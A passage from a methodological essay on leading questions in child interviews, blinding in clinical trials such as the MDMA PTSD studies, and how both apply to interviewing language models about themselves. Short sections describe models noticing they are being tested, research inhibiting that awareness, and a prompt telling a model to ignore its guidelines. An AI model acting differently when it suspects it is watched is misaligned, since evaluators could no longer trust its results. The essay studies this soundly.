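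The figures are less precise than the number of children suggests, because Leichtman and Ceci assigned eight whole classrooms, rather than individual children, to the groups. They did this to stop classmates from passing on details of their interviews. One unusual class could have shifted a group's result noticeably, but it is much less likely to explain the whole pattern, since errors in every column rise from the control group to the group that had both treatments. Five- and six-year-olds made fewer errors, but 30% of those who had both treatments still accused Sam unprompted.

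The false accounts were also convincing. Leichtman and Ceci showed videos of three children to 119 researchers and clinicians who worked on children's testimony. The audience rated the most accurate child least credible and the least accurate child most credible. With only three hand-picked videos, this was more a demonstration than a study of how adults judge children. But it is a reason to record the questions, because the answers alone may not reveal that anything went wrong.

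Other interviewing techniques can be more dangerous than suggestive questions. Garven, Wood and colleagues (1998), in *More than suggestion*, tested techniques taken from transcripts of the McMartin Preschool case, a mass-allegation case in California. Children interviewed with these techniques made 58% of the possible false accusations against a classroom visitor, compared with 17% for children who were asked only suggestive questions. The researchers attributed most of the difference to social influence and reinforcement, such as rewarding the answers an interviewer wants.

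In *Allegations of wrongdoing*, a follow-up that separated some of the components, Garven, Wood and Malpass (2000) interviewed 120 children aged five to seven. The false allegation rate was 35% among children who received reinforcement and 12% among controls. An interviewer can thus contaminate an account without supplying any details, just by reacting differently to different answers, and a log that records only documents and disclosures would not show this.

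Critics have objected that such experiments treat highly suggestive interviewing as normal. Schreiber and colleagues (2006) support part of this objection in *Suggestive interviewing in the McMartin Preschool and Kelly Michaels daycare abuse cases*. They coded 54 interviews and found suggestive techniques much more common in those two cases than in interviews by a child protection service. The experiments show the effects such techniques can have, but a court can't use them to estimate how many ordinary interviews go wrong.

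### The NICHD protocol

Most experts agree that the remedy is to let the child supply the information, but interviewers seldom do. Lamb, Orbach and colleagues (2007), in *A structured forensic interview protocol improves the quality and informativeness*, describe trained interviewers who knew the recommended practice but did not follow it, often while believing they did. Lamb and colleagues therefore wrote a structured interview guide at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD).

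The interviewer first explains that the child should describe only things that really happened, and may say "I don't know" or correct the interviewer. The two then build rapport, and the child practises by describing a recent neutral event in detail. Next, the interviewer uses the most open prompts possible to see whether the child will raise the event under investigation. The interviewer moves to more focused prompts, in a set order, only if the child does not raise it.

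If the child makes an allegation, the interviewer asks the child to describe everything that happened, then asks whether it happened once or more than once, then asks for more detail about things the child has mentioned. Specific questions come later. Questions that introduce new information come last, and only if essential facts are still missing. The order matters because anything the interviewer introduces can affect every later answer.

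Researchers check an interview by coding its transcript. They put most of the interviewer's utterances about the event into one of these categories:

- An **invitation** asks openly for an account, as in "Tell me everything that happened." A *cued* invitation points back to something the child said and asks for more about it.
- A **directive** question asks for a particular kind of information, such as a time or a colour, about something the child has mentioned.
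- An **option-posing** question raises something the child has not mentioned, and asks for a yes, a no or a choice.
- A **suggestive** utterance assumes something the child has not said, or signals which answer the interviewer expects.

Brief encouragements such as "uh-huh" also have their own category. The same words can belong in different categories, depending on what came before. "What colour was the shirt?" is directive if the child has mentioned a shirt and suggestive if not. A coder therefore has to read the transcript from the beginning.

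The coder then counts the new details in each answer and credits them to the type of utterance that prompted them. Here is an invented interview about a broken lamp.

| Interviewer | Type | Child's answer | New details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tell me everything that happened. | invitation | Ben threw a ball and it hit the lamp. | 5 |
| 2. You mentioned a ball. Tell me more about that. | cued invitation | It was red and he got it from the cupboard. | 3 |
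| 3. Where was the lamp? | directive | On the desk. | 1 |
| 4. Was a teacher in the room? | option-posing | Yes. | 1 |
| 5. Ben was angry, wasn't he? | suggestive | Yes, at Mia. | 2 |
| 6. What did he do when he was angry? | directive | He shouted. | 1 |
| 7. You said the ball hit the lamp. Then what happened? | cued invitation | It fell on the floor and the bulb broke. | 4 |

Invitations produced 12 of the 17 details (71%), and option-posing and suggestive questions produced 3 (18%). But question 6 counts as directive only because the child had agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that Ben was angry. Tracing the shouting back to question 5 raises the number of details that depend on the interviewer's information from 3 to 4. The fork question in the Michaels case also needs to be traced back to earlier questions.

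Ohrimenko's stricter rule would count every detail from answer 4 onwards as tainted, including the broken bulb. That is 8 of the 17 details, which seems excessive because the child had described the ball hitting the lamp before the interviewer introduced anything. Still, the codes in the table cannot rule out that the earlier questions influenced the last answer.

Field studies in four countries found that interviewers using the protocol asked at least three times as many open-ended questions as before, and about half as many option-posing and suggestive ones. Even preschoolers gave about half of their informative details, and more than 80% of their first disclosures, in response to free-recall prompts. Option-posing and suggestive questions still produced about a quarter of all details. These figures mostly measure interviewers' behavior. The evidence that children's accounts become more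 accurate comes largely from laboratory work, because field researchers seldom know what really happened to a child.

Training alone did little to improve how interviewers questioned children. In a comparison of four training programmes, interviewing improved clearly only when interviewers used the full protocol and kept attending regular workshops. In another study, after supervision and feedback stopped, interviewers asked fewer open questions over the next six months and introduced focused ones earlier in the interview than they had before. An instruction to be neutral is therefore poor evidence that an interviewer was neutral, and the same is true of the automated interviewers that question Claude models. Researchers can code transcripts of those automated interviews as they would transcripts of child interviews.

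### Interviewers who do not know the allegation

An interviewer who has not heard the allegation cannot put it into a question. Cantlon and colleagues (1996) found a higher disclosure rate in interviews by such "allegation-blind" interviewers than in interviews by informed ones. This eases the worry that blind interviewers will miss abuse, but it does not show how many of the disclosures were true. Checking that requires an event the researchers have observed. Rivard and colleagues (2016) studied blind interviewing with a mock crime, but their witnesses were adults, who are less easily led than preschoolers.

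Keeping the interviewer blind has practical drawbacks. If the child does not raise the event, the NICHD protocol moves to more focused prompts, which a blind interviewer lacks the information to write. The interviewer may also fail to recognise an important detail or fail to ask about it. The child may then need another interview, and multiple interviews are among the practices the New Jersey court criticised. The blinding is also incomplete, because anyone who works at a centre for suspected abuse can guess the general subject.

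Linear sequential unmasking is a compromise between telling a forensic examiner everything and telling them nothing. A fingerprint examiner first studies the mark from the crime scene and writes down its features, and only then sees the suspect's print. Dror and Kukucka (2021) extended the method to forensic judgments that do not involve a comparison. Examiners record a judgment based on the evidence alone before they receive any background information. They then receive further information in an order based on how relevant, objective and biasing each item is. The file shows what the examiner thought at each stage and which disclosure came before a change of mind.

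A child interviewer could work in the same way. The interviewer would ask open questions without knowing the allegation, write down what the child said, and then learn the allegation and ask any questions still needed. This would preserve a first account that the interviewer could not have steered towards the allegation, while still allowing follow-up questions. However, the later judgment would not be independent of the earlier one, because an interviewer who has committed to a view in writing may be slow to abandon it.

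### Children who do not want to tell

The most serious argument against strict non-leading questioning is that some abused children will not volunteer anything, as they may be frightened or loyal to the abuser. Lamb and colleagues concede that more than a third of suspected victims do not report abuse in formal interviews, even when there is clear evidence that it occurred. Their original protocol showed interviewers how to build rapport but did little about a child's reasons for staying silent, so an interview could avoid leading questions and still miss the abuse.

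How much suggestion to tolerate depends partly on whether a false accusation or a missed case of abuse seems worse, and no experiment can settle that. But interviewers can help a reluctant child without asking leading questions. The Revised NICHD Protocol tries to make disclosure easier through support. The Nuffield Foundation's *Timely disclosures mean timely interventions* (2019), by researchers working with Israel's forensic interviewing agency, reports that interviewers became more supportive and children more cooperative over the course of training.

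Supportive interviewing has to be distinguished from the reinforcement used in the McMartin experiments. An interviewer can thank a child for trying hard to remember, whatever the child says. But an interviewer who praises the child only after an accusation shows the child which answer to give. The reported benefit of support is greater cooperation, which does not necessarily make a child's account more accurate. Someone coding transcripts could at least check whether the interviewer encouraged the child as often after denials as after allegations.

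### From children to models

Several of these practices also work for interviewing models, with little change. A researcher can ask open questions first, record every session from its first message, and label each question with the information it introduced. The record should also include any praise or disappointment the interviewer expressed, because these enter the model's context like any other text. The reluctance problem has a parallel in Mythos Preview, which usually had to be pressed before it gave a qualified yes about being conscious.

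The biggest difference is that a researcher can return a model to exactly the same point before a leading question, ask a neutral question instead, and compare many answers to each. A child cannot unhear a suggestion, and the first interview may have altered the memory that a second one draws on. The New Jersey court therefore had to judge from indirect evidence whether a child's memory was still intact.

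This advantage is limited because researchers who use a commercial product may be unable to restore the same model version or hidden instructions. Models also may not respond to suggestion for the reasons children do. Preschoolers may defer to an adult, or confuse something they imagined with something they saw. Neither explanation transfers directly to a system that still has the interviewer's exact words in its context.

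The case for open questions is also weaker for models. In children, free recall is more likely to be accurate because it draws on a memory of the event. A model's reply to an open question about itself may draw on phrases from its training data, so it can be wrong even if the interviewer didn't influence it. Leichtman and Ceci could count false answers because they knew Sam Stone had never touched the bear. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a model regards its own retirement. Rerunning the interview can show that a suggestion changed the answer, but not which answer was true.

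## Blinding in clinical trials and the MDMA therapy studies

Clinical trials extend the idea behind allegation-blind interviewing to everyone whose expectations might affect the result. A patient who knows they have taken the new drug may feel better for that reason alone, and a doctor who knows may look harder for signs of improvement. Blinding keeps both from knowing which treatment the patient received. It can fail when the treatment's effects reveal who received it, as happened when researchers tested MDMA, also known as ecstasy, as part of a therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

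### Whom a trial can blind

A randomised trial assigns participants at random to the treatment being tested or to a comparison, often a placebo. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a commentary on the standard guideline for reporting such trials, lists five groups of people who could bias a result if they knew the assignments. The last column of the table adds the nearest equivalent of each group in a language model study.

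| Who | What knowing the treatment could change | In a study of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | What they report, and whether they drop out | The model under study |
| Healthcare provider | Extra care or encouragement | The interviewer |
| Data collector | How often they measure, and which readings they repeat | Whoever runs and records the sessions |
| Outcome assessor | How they judge unclear cases | The person or model scoring the answers |
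| Data analyst | Which time points and exclusions they choose | The researcher analysing the scores |

Readers can't tell from the label "double blind" which of these people were blinded. When researchers surveyed the investigators behind 200 trials described as double blind, they found 18 combinations of blinded groups. About one trial in five had not blinded the participants, the healthcare providers or the data collectors. The commentary therefore asks authors to name each group that was blinded.

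Participants can also be blind to the hypothesis when they can't be blind to the treatment. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion commentary for trial protocols, describes a study of light therapy for depression. Participants could see whether their light was bright blue or dim red, but the researchers told them only that the study compared two forms of light therapy, not that the red light was the placebo. Similarly, a language model can't be blind to a transcript that a researcher pastes into the conversation, but the researcher can avoid telling it what effect the transcript is expected to have.

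Blinding starts once a participant has joined a group. Before that, a trial needs allocation concealment, which stops the staff who enrol participants from knowing which group comes next. A recruiter who knows the next place is in the placebo group might hold back a very sick patient, and the groups would then differ before treatment began. Many trials use a central computer that gives out each assignment only after enrolment. Others use numbered, opaque, sealed envelopes. One research team lined its envelopes with aluminium foil so that nobody could read them against a strong light, and filmed each sealed envelope with the participant's details on it.

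Staff can sometimes work out the next assignment without opening anything. Many trials randomise in blocks to keep the groups equal in size. If staff know that a block has six places, three for each treatment, and learn that the first three participants received treatment A, they know that the next three will receive B. The protocol commentary advises keeping the block size in a separate document that recruiters can't see. Researchers who hand-pick conversations for a study of a model run the same risk if they know which condition the next conversation will enter.

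### When someone has to break the code

A doctor treating a serious reaction may need to know what the patient took. Under the good clinical practice guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), investigators may break the blinding code only as the protocol permits, but they should be able to do so without delay in an emergency. They should promptly document any premature unblinding, including accidental unblinding, and explain it to the sponsor.

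Unblinding procedures vary between trials. In DOLFIN, a UK study of feed supplements for newborn babies, under the *Trial protocol*, the clinician receives a single-use access code in a sealed envelope and has to enter the reason for unblinding in the randomisation database. In two trials of etrasimod, a drug for ulcerative colitis, investigators had to record the date and reason and notify the sponsor within 24 hours. The published report states that they broke the code for four participants, all on etrasimod.

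Labeling treatments with a unique code for each participant means that revealing one participant's treatment doesn't reveal anyone else's. If every bottle of the drug carries the letter A instead, learning what one participant received reveals the treatment of everyone in the trial.

An unblinded participant should normally stay in the trial. SPIRIT's commentary says that researchers shouldn't automatically stop collecting data from someone who departs from the treatment plan, and recommends analysing all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to. The ICH guideline warns that losing data already collected may bias the results. The same reasoning applies to unblinding, because emergencies aren't equally common in both groups. Suppose 50 of 100 people improve on a drug and 45 of 100 improve on placebo. Doctors unblind ten people in the drug group after severe reactions, and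 none of the ten improves. If the analyst drops them, the improvement rate on the drug rises to 50 out of 90, or 56%, and the drug's advantage grows from 5 percentage points to 11.

A blinded assessor is easier to replace than a participant. In a Swedish trial of online therapy, *Huddinge Online Prolonged Exposure therapy (HOPE) for adults with posttraumatic stress disorder*, an assessor who accidentally learns a participant's group stops the assessment. Another blind assessor restarts it, and the first does not see that participant at later follow-ups. A researcher who uses one model to score another's answers can easily do the same. If the scoring model has seen the name of the condition, a new instance can score a copy with the name removed.

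### Why MDMA was hard to hide

*MDMA-assisted therapy for moderate to severe PTSD* (Mitchell, Ot’alora G. and colleagues, 2023) reports the second of two phase 3 trials, the large trials that companies run before seeking approval. The researchers randomised 104 people to MDMA or placebo. Both groups received the same therapy, including three eight-hour sessions, about a month apart, in which they took the drug or the placebo. On a standard 80-point scale of PTSD severity, the average score fell by 23.7 points with MDMA and 14.8 with placebo, a difference of 8.9 points and an effect size of 0.7 standard deviations. The first trial, *MDMA-assisted therapy for severe PTSD* (2021), had 90 participants and an effect size of 0.91.

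MDMA has strong effects within hours that the placebo did not reproduce. Eighteen of the 53 people in the MDMA group sweated heavily, compared with three of the 51 in the placebo group. Eight had blurred vision and eight felt jittery, while nobody on placebo reported either. Nearly half of all participants had taken MDMA before the trial, so many of them presumably knew what to expect. Researchers use the term functional unblinding when participants can work out which treatment they received from its effects, without being told.

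Mitchell and colleagues expected the problem and focused on keeping the assessors blinded. A central pool of assessors interviewed participants by video without knowing the study design, the treatment or how many sessions the person had completed. No assessor rated the same participant twice. The researchers told participants to keep guesses about their treatment to themselves, and told assessors to avoid papers and talks on MDMA therapy.

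These precautions protect against bias from assessors who hope the drug works, but they can't do much about participants' hopes, because the assessor scores what the participant describes. If someone sincerely reports fewer nightmares because they expected to get better, even a blind assessor will record an improvement. People in the placebo group may also have been disappointed. Eight of them left the trial early, compared with one in the MDMA group, and the researchers accept that disappointment could be part of the reason.

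They still argue that expectations had a limited effect, because the two groups' outcomes had not diverged after the first drug session, not all the placebo dropouts left straight after that session, and some participants guessed their treatment wrongly. In *Expectancy Effects Cannot Be Neglected in MDMA-Assisted Therapy Research*, Flameling, Aday and van Elk (2023) find these arguments unconvincing because most participants had broken the blind.

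The point about the first session has some merit, because participants could already feel the drug by then. But that session used a lower dose, and a person's hopes may well grow over three months of treatment. The wrong guesses came almost entirely from the placebo group, so they are weak evidence about expectations among people who took MDMA. The argument is hard to settle because the trial did not measure what participants expected at the start.

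### Measuring how well blinding held

Some trials ask participants to guess their treatment. The Bang blinding index turns the guesses from one group into a number:

Bang index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all participants who were asked

People who answer "don't know" count in the total. If 35 of 50 participants guess correctly, 10 guess wrongly and 5 don't know, the index is (35 − 10) / 50 = 0.50. A value of 1 means everyone guessed correctly, −1 means everyone guessed wrongly, and 0 means right and wrong guesses balance. Researchers often treat values within 0.2 of zero as acceptable, though *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) describes the cut-offs as ad hoc.

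The participants in the second MDMA trial answered a survey at the end of the study:

| Group | Correct | Wrong | Couldn't tell | Bang index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDMA | 49 | 1 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Placebo with therapy | 33 | 9 | 2 | 0.55 |

Blinding failed almost completely in the MDMA group and substantially in the placebo group. The placebo figure may be too low, because seven people in that group have no recorded guess, and some of them had probably dropped out after concluding they were not getting the drug.

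The older James index gives one value for the whole trial, from 0 for no blinding to 1 for perfect blinding. It gives a "don't know" a weight of 1, a wrong guess 0.5 and a correct guess 0, then compares the result with chance. It is about 0.15 for the MDMA trial, which agrees with the Bang index. The two indices can disagree when many people are unsure. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100, 15 people guess correctly, nobody guesses wrongly and 85 don't know. The James index is 0.85, which looks like excellent blinding, and the Bang index is 0.15 in each group, which is also acceptable by the usual cut-off, even though everyone who guessed was right.

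Looking at one group alone can also mislead. In a Chinese acupuncture trial, all 42 people who received real acupuncture guessed correctly, for a Bang index of 1. But 19 of the 21 people who received the sham version also thought it was real, for an index of −0.81. The participants could hardly tell the treatments apart. Nearly all of them assumed they had received the real one, so that belief could not explain much of a difference between the groups.

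Patients may also guess correctly because the treatment works. Suppose a drug with no noticeable side effects relieves 70 of 100 patients, and a placebo relieves 30 of 100. At the end, everyone who feels better guesses "drug" and everyone else guesses "placebo". Seventy people in each group are right and 30 are wrong, so the Bang index is 0.40 in both. Nobody had any idea what they were taking until they noticed how they felt, so the guesses can't have caused the improvement.

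This is why the CONSORT commentary doesn't call for researchers to test blinding, although it encourages those who do to report the results in full. The same objection applies to the MDMA survey because it came at the end of the trial. Of the 52 people in the MDMA group, 45 gave a positive mental or emotional effect as a reason for their guess. They could have meant effects in the hours after taking the drug or lasting relief from PTSD, and only the former would show that the experience of taking the drug had revealed their treatment. The physical effects, which 29 people cited, make that likely in many cases. A guess collected straight after the first session would have been easier to interpret, but it would have made participants think about the question for the rest of the trial.

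### What the regulator decided

The sponsor, Lykos Therapeutics, asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve the treatment. In slides for a public meeting of outside advisers in June 2024, FDA staff described both trials as positive, with clinically meaningful improvement. The staff also wrote that MDMA's immediate effects make it "nearly impossible" to blind a study. According to Scientific American's *FDA’s Rejection of MDMA Psychotherapy for Trauma Draws Criticism from Psychedelic Experts*, one of the advisers' main worries was that they couldn't separate the drug's effect from a placebo effect. The advisers voted 9 to 2 against the treatment on effectiveness and 10 to 1 against it on the balance of benefits and risks, as Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA rejects Lykos MDMA PTSD drug* (2024) reported.

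The FDA refused approval on 9 August 2024 and asked for another phase 3 trial. Lykos disagreed, and Clinical Trials Arena quotes the company as saying there was "a very low likelihood" that functional unblinding could adequately explain the effect.

In September 2025, the FDA published its letter rejecting MDMA therapy, over a year after sending it. Functional unblinding is not among the three grounds for refusal that *Unpacking FDA’s MDMA Rejection Letter and the Road Ahead for Lykos*, from the industry news site Psychedelic Alpha, identifies in the letter. The three grounds are a failure to record some of the drug's effects, too little evidence that the benefit lasts, and selection bias, which HCPLive (2025) links to participants' earlier use of MDMA.

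The first of these is partly a problem of record-keeping. The FDA wanted Lykos to record every event during the sessions, including pleasant ones, so that the agency could judge the risk of abuse. In its training slides, Lykos told trial sites not to count "positive or favorable effects" as adverse events. Most people in the MDMA group said they had recognised the drug by these effects. A complete record would have helped show when each participant could have worked out their treatment.

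The letter recommends another randomised, double-blind trial, with participants remaining blinded during long-term follow-up. A trial with an ordinary placebo seems unlikely to achieve that, given what the agency's staff had said. One partial remedy is an active placebo, which imitates some of the drug's side effects. The protocol for a later trial in the US Veterans Affairs health system, *Adapted Massed Exposure Therapy Enhanced with MDMA for PTSD (aMETEMP)*, names the lack of an active comparator and the broken blind as major concerns about the two earlier trials. After the letter's release, MAPS (2025), the organisation that founded Lykos, repeated its support for the treatment and said that the refusal prolongs unnecessary suffering.

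### How much blinding matters

None of this shows how large the bias was. Two well-known studies of blinding seem to have opposite findings about how large it usually is.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) collected 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome. They compared the assessors' odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so lower values favour the treatment. Unblinded assessors judged the treatments more favourably, with odds ratios that were on average 0.64 times those of the blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). At that average, if blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded assessors would find 0.80 × 0.64 = 0.51.

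The MetaBLIND study (2020) compared whole trials with each other. It covered 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, each pooling trials of similar treatments, and found no average difference between trials with and without blinding. For patient-reported outcomes, the corresponding ratio for trials that did not blind patients was 0.91 (interval 0.61 to 1.34). For trials with unblinded assessors, it was close to 1.

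Both findings can be right. When blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same outcome in the same trial, little differs between them except whether they know which treatment each patient received. Trials without blinding also differ from blinded ones in size, funding, the care patients receive and other ways, some of which may hide a bias. Researchers probably arrange two sets of assessors mainly where they expect judgement to matter, so the 36% exaggeration may not apply to trials in general. The interval for patient-reported outcomes is also wide enough to include a large bias or none.

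The MDMA studies illustrate another weakness of comparing blinded with unblinded trials. They would count as blinded because the researchers gave a placebo and kept the treatment assignments secret. If participants in many "blinded" trials know what they took, the two sets of trials differ less than they appear to, and comparing them will understate the effect of real blinding.

The CONSORT commentary concludes that studies have usually linked a lack of blinding to exaggerated effects, though some have not, and that blinding matters most for subjective outcomes such as pain. An assessor's hopes are unlikely to affect whether a death is recorded, but they can more easily affect a rating of PTSD severity. Neither study gives a standard figure to subtract from the MDMA result of 8.9 points, but it is reasonable to treat that result as more uncertain than its confidence interval indicates.

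### People who know they are using an AI

Studies of AI assistants often can't blind their participants. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether language models help beginners with biology problems that matter for biosecurity. Beginners with access to models, mostly from 2025, were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. All participants knew which group they were in, because no placebo exists for an AI assistant. The researchers acknowledge that participants' expectations could have biased the estimate. For example, someone without the assistant might give up sooner.

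They did blind other parts of the study. The language models that annotated participants' written comments were not given the group each comment came from, and the staff who collected the data had no access to most of the correct answers. Many tasks also had fixed answers, so a scorer's hopes were less able to affect the results. Lower effort could explain part of the gap, but seems unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

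Blinding is possible when people see only the AI's finished work. In a US trial, cardiologists reviewed heart measurements made by either an AI system or a human sonographer, then guessed which had made them. For the AI's measurements, they guessed correctly 557 times, guessed wrongly 427 times and answered "don't know" 756 times. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues calculate a Bang index of 0.07 for the AI group and 0.09 for the sonographer group, which means the cardiologists could barely tell the difference.

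### Asking a model which condition it is in

Researchers can calculate the same index for a model. Suppose they repeat Anthropic's comparison of leading interviewers, with 50 interviews that lead the model in a positive direction and 50 in a negative one, and then ask the model which kind it had. After the positive interviews it answers "positive" 35 times, "negative" 10 times and "don't know" 5 times, for an index of (35 − 10) / 50 = 0.50. After the negative interviews it answers "positive" 32 times, "negative" 12 times and "don't know" 6 times, for an index of (12 − 32) / 50 = −0.40. The model mostly assumes that interviewers lean positive, much as the acupuncture patients assumed that their needles were real, so the 0.50 alone is not clear evidence that blinding was lost.

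Asking the model to guess its condition is itself an injection, because the question tells the model that there are two conditions and what they are. The question should therefore come after every answer the researcher wants to use. Better still, the researcher can ask it in a copy of the conversation. This makes it possible to collect a guess at every stage without affecting later turns, which no clinical trial can do with a patient. But the guess shows only what the model can work out when asked, and it may not have been working this out when it gave its earlier answers.

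Models can also raise, unprompted, the possibility that they are being tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model does this in 90 of 100 test conversations. Raising the possibility is weaker than guessing that the conversation is a test, and the count leaves out ordinary conversations. If the model raised it just as often in those, it would be unable to tell the two apart.

Constant suspicion could still shift the results in both arms of an experiment equally, leaving the difference between them unchanged. The welfare setting could do the same in the comparison of leading interviewers.

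A model may also suspect that it is being tested without saying so, and then neither its answers nor a blinding index will reveal the suspicion. Anthropic looked for this unspoken awareness in Mythos Preview's internal activity, and also ran tests that inhibited the representations associated with it. If inhibiting them changes a model's behaviour, the suspicion was probably affecting that behaviour, unless the inhibition also disturbed something else.

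## What a model brings from training: two studies

A new conversation clears the context but not what the model learned in training. When a researcher asks the model to judge data or describe itself, the answer may come from training text, and a log of the conversation won't show that. Two studies from 2026 look for this influence. One hides names from a model to see how its answers change, and the other searches training text for the sentences models use about themselves.

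### Replacing names with codes

Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, describes a system in which a language model ranks genes as possible targets for cancer drugs. The model's task was to judge each gene from a table of measurements, but it had also read about many of the genes in training. The protocol for detecting this has six steps:

1. Find the columns that identify each item, such as gene names or stock tickers.
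2. Replace every name with a code, such as Gene_088, and use the same code wherever that name appears.
3. Look for other features that give the identity away. A company's sector and market value, for example, are enough to identify most of the largest companies. The analyst can rescale such a feature, group its values into ranges or drop it.
4. Shuffle the rows.
5. Give the coded table to the model in a fresh session, and the same table with real names to the same model in another.
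6. Turn the codes back into names and compare the two answers.

For each of four cancers, Claude received 100 candidate genes and ranked the best 20, with instructions to use only the measurements supplied. The lists it produced from coded and named genes shared 84% of their genes on average, ranging from 75% for a type of brain cancer to 90% for a leukaemia and a type of colorectal cancer. In the colorectal list, the well-known cancer gene KRAS ranked fifth under its code and first under its name. Claude justified first place by citing "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", a fact about existing drugs that was not in the table. In the brain cancer list, the much more obscure gene DPP8 fell from third when coded to ninth when named.

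Cuccarese also asked the model to pick the 20 best-value shares from about 500 large US companies. In five repeats, revealing the tickers changed six to eight of the 20 picks.

Some of these differences may be random variation between runs. The cancer results come from one coded run and one named run for each cancer, which Cuccarese acknowledges as a limitation. The five repeats of the share test show how much the gap between coded and named lists varies, but the paper doesn't report how far two coded lists differ from each other.

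The coded and named lists in the cancer test differed in 3.25 of 20 places on average, or 16%. Suppose, hypothetically, that two coded runs share 18 of their 20 genes on average, and so do two named runs. Then about two of the 3.25 places would have differed anyway, and the names would account for only about 1.25 places, or 6% of the list.

Cuccarese argues that the shifts are too consistent to be noise. Two tickers rose in four of the five runs when the model could see them, and a third rose in three. But a ticker equally likely to rise or fall would rise in at least four of five runs about 19% of the time, and with so many tickers a few would do so by chance. The remark about RAS inhibitors is better evidence because it shows that knowledge from training entered the answer. It doesn't show how far that knowledge moved KRAS up the list, because a model's stated reason may not be what determined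 the ranking.

The code Gene_088 may not have hidden KRAS either. Cuccarese warns that a mutation frequency of 42% in colorectal cancer effectively identifies KRAS, yet the model's explanation for ranking Gene_088 gives a frequency of 42.1%. Another version of the explanation mentions "GTPase domain mutations", although none of the listed measurements describes protein domains. If the model recognised the gene, its training influenced both lists, and comparing them understates that influence. A researcher could check by asking the model to name Gene_088 in a copy of the session, as trials ask participants to guess which treatment they received.

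None of this shows whether coded or named lists are better, and Cuccarese doesn't claim it does. Both lists included all 11 approved drug targets among the candidates for the four cancers, so neither could have scored higher than the other on that measure.

Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, tested their blinding more thoroughly. They asked nine models from 2025 to predict properties of molecules from written formulas, at six levels of blinding, from full information to almost none. At the strictest level, they hid the property's name, inverted and rescaled its values, and replaced the symbols in the formulas. They also tried the method on boiling points from Wikipedia, many of which the models had memorised. Hiding only the property's name did not prevent recall, because the stronger models could identify the property from the examples.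 Recall fell to about chance only when the researchers disguised the formulas as well.

Prior knowledge did not always help. For lipophilicity, which is how readily a compound dissolves in fat, the strictest blinding reduced the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions and the measured values from about 0.72 to 0.35. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model predicting a different property, the correlation instead rose from about 0.06 to 0.44, apparently because the model's existing assumptions were misleading. Busch and colleagues ran each setting only twice and treat most smaller differences as tentative, but the confidence interval for this rise was well above zero.

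### Where a model learned to deny being conscious

Codes don't help much in an interview about the model itself, because the question has to be about "you". *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) examines the training text instead. It uses Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models whose developers published intermediate versions. The study covers 66 checkpoints, or saved versions, from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. With three later versions of OLMo 2 included, it draws on about 90,000 sampled continuations.

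Šekrst counted phrases in four bodies of text. The Pile and Dolma are huge pretraining collections, though Dolma only approximates the text OLMo 2 was trained on. The other two are much smaller. One contains example dialogues used to train a model to act as an assistant, and the other contains pairs of answers used to train it on which kind of answer people prefer. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text).

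| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as an AI language model | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| I am an AI | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| I don't have feelings | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
| I don't have time | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The standard denial became OLMo 2's default wording through training on example dialogues that someone had selected for the purpose. Šekrst had expected the model to pick it up earlier, from web text, which by then included chatbot transcripts. After four trillion tokens of pretraining, however, the model gave "feelings" a probability of 0.0013 as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have". After training on the example dialogues, about 0.65 billion tokens, the probability was 0.246.

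The finished model's answers depended heavily on how the researcher worded the prompt. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 samples when asked "Are you conscious?" It claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines about discussing its own consciousness and answer plainly. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human's day in 24 of 25, with walks by the river and birdsong in the morning.

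The biggest effect came from removing the chat template, the markers in a chat model's input that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Users never see these markers. When Šekrst removed them and kept the wording of the questions, the share of the finished model's continuations in which it referred to itself as an AI fell from 33.8% to 5.2%. Affirmative answers to a set of direct questions, most of them about its inner life, rose from 8.0% to 32.4%. Without the markers, the model may have been continuing a document instead of answering as an assistant, so the two sets of answers may come from different tasks. Either way, a record of the context should include the template.

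### When a self-report counts as evidence

Šekrst proposes two conditions that a report must meet before anyone treats it as evidence of the state it describes.

The **reference condition** requires the "I" in the report to refer to the system producing the report. The OLMo 2 base model, which had only been pretrained, did not meet this condition. Of the continuations in which it spoke as an AI in the first person, 74% came from prompts asking it to continue a story about a chatbot.

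The **causation condition** requires the reported state to help cause the report. A listener can't learn today's weather from an old recording of someone saying "It's raining", however sincere the speaker was. To test a model's report, a researcher would change the internal state, keep the prompt the same and see whether the report changes. The researcher must also identify that state without relying on the reports it is meant to explain.

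Preference training gives no reason to think that a report meets the causation condition. Raters choosing between two answers see only the text, so they would reward a denial equally whether it was true or false. A trained denial of consciousness is therefore no better as evidence than a trained claim of it, yet companies and journalists are more likely to question the claims.

Šekrst concludes that nobody has shown these reports to depend on the states they describe, which is a weaker claim than saying that they don't. This caution is justified, because people also learn from others how to talk about their feelings. Their reports still count as evidence because researchers can show that the reports vary with factors such as the strength of a stimulus. Similarly, the source of a model's sentence explains its wording, but something else could still affect when the model produces it.

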